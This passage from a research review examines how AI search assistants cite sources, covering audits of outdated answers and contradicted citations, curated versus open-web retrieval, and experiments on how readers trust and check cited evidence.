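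For each fact, the researchers then gave the same ten saved search results to Luna and six configurations of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The results always included the page with the current value. The researchers also counted contradicted citations, where the cited page contradicts the answer. Walters and colleagues call these "unfaithful", but a citation is faithful only if the model used the cited page, and they did not test that.

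| Model | Open questions right | Episodes with no page opened | Answers with a contradicted citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own search | 93.5% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| Luna, saved results | 91.8% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
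| qwen3-8b | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

Luna opened pages far more often with the saved results than with its own search, so how often a model opens pages depends on the search tool as well as the model. Contradicted citations were almost absent for facts that had not changed, except with qwen3-8b, where the rate was 4.0%.

Across all seven configurations with saved results, errors were more common when the model had opened no page:

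| | No page opened | Page opened but not cited | Opened page cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer out of date | 6.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Contradicted citation | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

These totals don't prove that skipping the pages caused the errors. The weakest model, qwen3-8b, also skipped pages most often, which would produce some of the difference. The subject mattered too. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of sports answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 2.1% when the model cited a page it had opened. For 70% of the sports facts, at least one snippet in the search results named the old club.

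A more direct test used 50 false claims that an athlete still played for a former club. The table shows how often three models accepted them, excluding empty replies.

| Model | No documents | Saved search results | Right page placed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

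Gemma failed 14 times with search results, each time without opening a page, and it made no errors when it was given the page. Supplying the page removed nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's errors and half of qwen3-8b's. But the models given the page also didn't see a list of snippets that might mention the old club, so reading the page may not account for all of the gain. Qwen accepted far more false claims with search results than with no documents.

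To study the remaining errors, the researchers measured how strongly each layer of a model favoured each of two answers. Their prompt stated that the footballer Anthony Gordon played for Newcastle United, then supplied a page saying that he played for Barcelona. When a model kept the old club in cases like this, the page had still strengthened the new club inside the model, but had weakened the old one much less than in successful cases. The old club was in the prompt, so this doesn't show that the model was relying on parametric memory.

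Luna's failures were not limited to its own search tool. The models with saved results gave a contradicted citation 20% of the time on prompts where Luna had given one with its own search, compared with about 5% on other prompts. Some questions seem to lead many models to make this error.

A reader who opens the cited page would catch many of the outdated answers. When the researchers asked an open question and requested sources, 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 citations for current answers. The PayPal example is harder to catch because an old article that still names Chriss supports the wrong answer, so a reader would have to notice the article's date.

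The logs of opened pages also give some evidence, which most audits lack, of whether a model used the pages it cites. If it cites a page it never opened during that search, it must have relied on the snippet, another source or its memory. If it did open the page, the log doesn't show whether the answer came from it.

Walters and colleagues had a person confirm every contradicted citation. A language model helped with the grading, but it could only pass a citation, and only by quoting words that a program then found on the page. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the research organisation RAND, supports this caution. AI systems sorted claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness and chose the right one only 48% to 54% of the time. This suggests that a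 fully automated audit of complex documents could make many errors, although the benchmark does not test search assistants.

### Curated collections and the open web

A citation can support an answer and still lead to a poor source. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested this with Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The team was preparing to relaunch it before a referendum on resuming Iceland's membership talks.

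A Google Gemini model wrote 287 questions using material from the public debate. A Gemini model then answered each question twice, once from about 670 articles the service had published between 2011 and 2013, and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged sources they considered unfit.

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed (35%). Of the 110 flagged sources, they considered 87 untrustworthy and 23 irrelevant. Common complaints were that a page came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece. A typical web answer cited about six sources, so the reviewers objected to roughly one citation in ten.

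The reviewers flagged a source in only 6% of the answers from the curated articles, but this figure isn't comparable. They could flag those articles only for being out of date, because editors had already approved them.

The curated collection's main weakness was coverage. Reviewers judged that 48.5% of the answers based on it addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of those based on web search. When the model didn't address a question using the collection, it usually said that the articles didn't contain enough information. When it did, its factual accuracy was about the same as with web search, and reviewers considered more of its answers nearly ready to publish.

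Web answers with a flagged source did not differ significantly from other web answers in how well they read, whether they addressed the question or whether they avoided invented details. However, reviewers were willing to publish 47% of the answers with a flagged source, compared with 81% of the others.

These are individual judgements about trustworthiness, and other reviewers might disagree. Two reviewers independently flagged sources in the same answer only six times, too few to measure how consistent the reviewers were.

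The team had given the model a list of preferred websites and told it to avoid blogs and partisan pages. Even with the list, only 21% of citations went to listed sites. When the team removed the list in a separate experiment, that share fell to 12%.

### Comparing audits over time

Search assistants change often, so an audit describes only the versions tested. The BBC published results from two rounds of its news audit in 2025, and the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between them. Some of that drop may come from differences between the rounds, because the European Broadcasting Union revised the method and used the free versions of the assistants in the second.

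Results from different audits are even harder to compare. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that about 25% of citations did not support the sentence they were attached to, including citations to irrelevant pages. In 2026, Walters and colleagues found that 2.6% of Luna's answers cited a page that contradicted the answer. These figures do not show that citations became ten times more reliable, because the second audit counted only contradictions and reported a share of answers rather than of citations.

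The same model can cite different sources under slightly different conditions. In the Icelandic study, the web-search system never cited RÚV, the country's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in any of its 287 answers. When Einarsson and colleagues reran the questions for their experiment with the list of websites, the system cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. They used the same Gemini model and search tool and a nearly identical prompt. The main differences were that the model now returned citations in a fixed format and the runs took place a few days apart.

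## How readers respond to cited evidence

Most readers rarely open the pages an answer cites, unlike the people who audited search assistants, whose task required it. Experiments suggest that some readers trust an answer more just because it has citations.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is what a reader believes about an answer, reliance is whether they act on it, and accuracy is whether they end up right. These do not always occur together. For example, a reader may doubt the year an assistant gives for a bridge's opening but use it anyway because they have nothing better.

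Experimenters usually measure trust with a rating scale and reliance by how often people give the same answer as the AI. More reliance does harm when the AI is wrong, so citations are most useful if they make readers rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

### How often people open sources

The best evidence on everyday behaviour comes from Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), who analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results that cites sources. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview.

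People clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15%) and were more likely to stop browsing (26%, compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but that doesn't prove the summaries caused them.

The 1% figure may be slightly too low. Pew Research Center's researchers counted clicks on at most three sources per summary, and the Center reports that 88% of the summaries cited three or more. They also collected the summaries in April, so some may have differed from the ones people saw in March.

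Surveys give higher figures. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, describes a UK survey for the publishers' association AOP in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. Those users could be telling the truth and still open links for only a few answers.

People open more sources in experiments, but still not many. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked on them only about 12% of the time. The students still rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5.

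In an experiment with 308 participants, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people opened at least one source in 26% of the tasks that offered them. Of the participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one in every such task. The rate was 64% in a smaller study where 16 people described their thoughts aloud to a researcher, which may have made them more careful.

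### Whether citations raise trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations per answer. Some of those who saw citations were given irrelevant links taken from other people's questions. ChatGPT had not used even the relevant links, which came from a web search run after it had written its answer.

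Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After accounting for differences such as age and education, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which puts it about 0.13 points higher than with no citations. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, but in their main analysis they compared random citations only with relevant ones. They compared random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations people had checked, and found no significant difference.

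The lower rating for random citations is also hard to explain. Citations appeared as numbers, and people saw the web address only if they hovered over one, which they did for 193 of 1,976 cited answers (10%). For the other 90%, random and relevant citations looked the same. If the whole effect came from the answers people checked, the ratings of those answers would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, and people did not rate later answers lower after seeing a random address. Some of the difference may therefore be due to chance. The analysis also treated the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so its results look more certain than they are.

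People who checked a citation, which meant looking at its web address but not opening the page, tended to trust the answer less. However, participants chose whether to check, so they may have done so because they already had doubts, as Ding and colleagues had predicted. The experiment therefore can't show that checking lowered trust. To test that, researchers would need to assign some people to check and others not to.

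*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 US adults saw Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale. When the researchers replaced one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. The other links still worked, so people might react more strongly if every link failed.

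Both experiments suggest that citations raise readers' trust a little, even when readers don't know whether the citations support the answer. Neither experiment measured whether readers ended up with the right answer.

### Relying on right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured reliance and accuracy as well as confidence. They gave people difficult yes-or-no and two-choice questions with answers from an AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

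| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Without sources or an explanation, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

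Even so, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources alone. They were also more confident in their final answers than people who saw no sources, although most of those answers were wrong. The links were real and most led to accurate pages, so poor sources might not have helped at all.

Some wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves, which people could have noticed without opening anything. For example, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong answers with explanations.

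Citations can also mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. In the think-aloud study, one participant took a citation to mean that the information "came from this source". The planting and substitution experiments showed that the information may not have come from the cited source.

### Reading the evidence or an explanation of it

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether people judge claims better after reading evidence or a model's explanation of it. Each of 80 people judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a dataset of claims written to fool readers. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and a third saw the claims with an explanation ChatGPT had written from the same passages.

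Accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation was much faster, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 minutes for the passages. But the similar averages hide a large difference on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
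| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people judged claims less accurately than they did with no help. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't fully solve this, although people spent 2.7 minutes per claim, about as long as with the passages alone. Showing arguments for both sides made people less likely to follow ChatGPT's mistakes but also less likely to accept its correct judgements. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

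Whether passages or explanations give better results overall depends on how often the model is right. If a is the share of claims it gets right, and people keep responding as they did here, explanations give higher accuracy when

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

This holds when a is above about 0.70. ChatGPT was right on 78% of these claims, and current models would probably do better. Explanations may therefore save time and improve average accuracy, but the passages protect readers better when the model is wrong, which is worth the extra time when a mistake would be serious.

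Kim and colleagues' results follow a similar pattern. When Theta was right half the time, people were most accurate with sources alone (52.6%, compared with 51.5% with sources and an explanation). If Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, accuracy would be about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both.

### Designs that make checking easier

A citation to a whole page leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) calls the difficulty of checking a citation "verification complexity". Of the four search products it discusses, Perplexity, SearchGPT and YouChat cited entire sources, while Google Gemini pointed users to specific sentences.

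Quotations can reduce this work. Slobodkin and colleagues' shorter citations saved readers time, as described earlier, and *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) reports that people found answers with quotations easier to verify. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies the idea to medicine, with answers that quote clinical guidelines. But its tests simulate a reader's checks with software, so they can't show whether busy clinicians would read the quotations.

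In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) used coloured highlights to link facts in a model's answer to the same facts in the question. The highlights cut average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds and helped people recognise correct answers, but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones. Quotations from web pages might have a different effect, because these highlights pointed to the question rather than to outside sources. In Schuff and colleagues' user study, however, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the supporting facts were more closely tied to the answer.

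Another approach is to mark claims that may be wrong. Li and Aral highlighted statements with valid references in green and claims that conflicted with evidence they had found online in orange. They told participants that green meant Google had found similar content, and that orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Trust was 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange highlights than when they saw both colours.

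That may have been a good result, because other sources did conflict with the claims in orange. But the experiment didn't measure accuracy, so it isn't clear whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones or just more doubtful. These answers also had no links, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting would encourage people to open sources.

### How many errors checking catches

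The expected number of errors that readers catch by opening sources is

answers × share wrong × share opened × share of mismatches noticed

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 10% are wrong. If readers open a source for 10% of answers and notice half of the mismatches, they catch 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 errors and miss 95. These three rates are illustrative, and the table shows the results for other rates, still assuming 100 wrong answers.

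| Answers with a source opened | Mismatches noticed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (measured on Google) | 50% (illustrative) | 0.5 |
| 10% (illustrative) | 50% (illustrative) | 5 |
| 10% (illustrative) | 100% (illustrative) | 10 |
| 25% (measured by Kim and colleagues for wrong answers) | 50% (illustrative) | 12.5 |

Even readers who notice every mismatch can catch errors only in the answers they check. In the first example, if they reject the 5 errors they caught and accept the other 995 answers, 95 of those are still wrong, so checking lowers the error rate only from 10% to about 9.5%.

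Readers could do better by checking mainly the answers that are likely to be wrong. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment showed no sign of doing this, opening sources for 25.0% of wrong answers and 26.6% of right ones.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Part of that gap may exist because more careful people chose to open sources. Comparing all the wrong answers with sources to all those without is fairer, because the researchers controlled which answers had sources. People avoided the error in about 27% of cases with sources and 20% without, so sources prevented roughly 8 errors for every 100 wrong answers.

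That estimate comes from a test in which most of the linked pages were accurate. If the cited page contains the same mistake as the answer, as the old article about PayPal's CEO did, readers have no mismatch to notice, and opening the page may make them more confident in the wrong answer.
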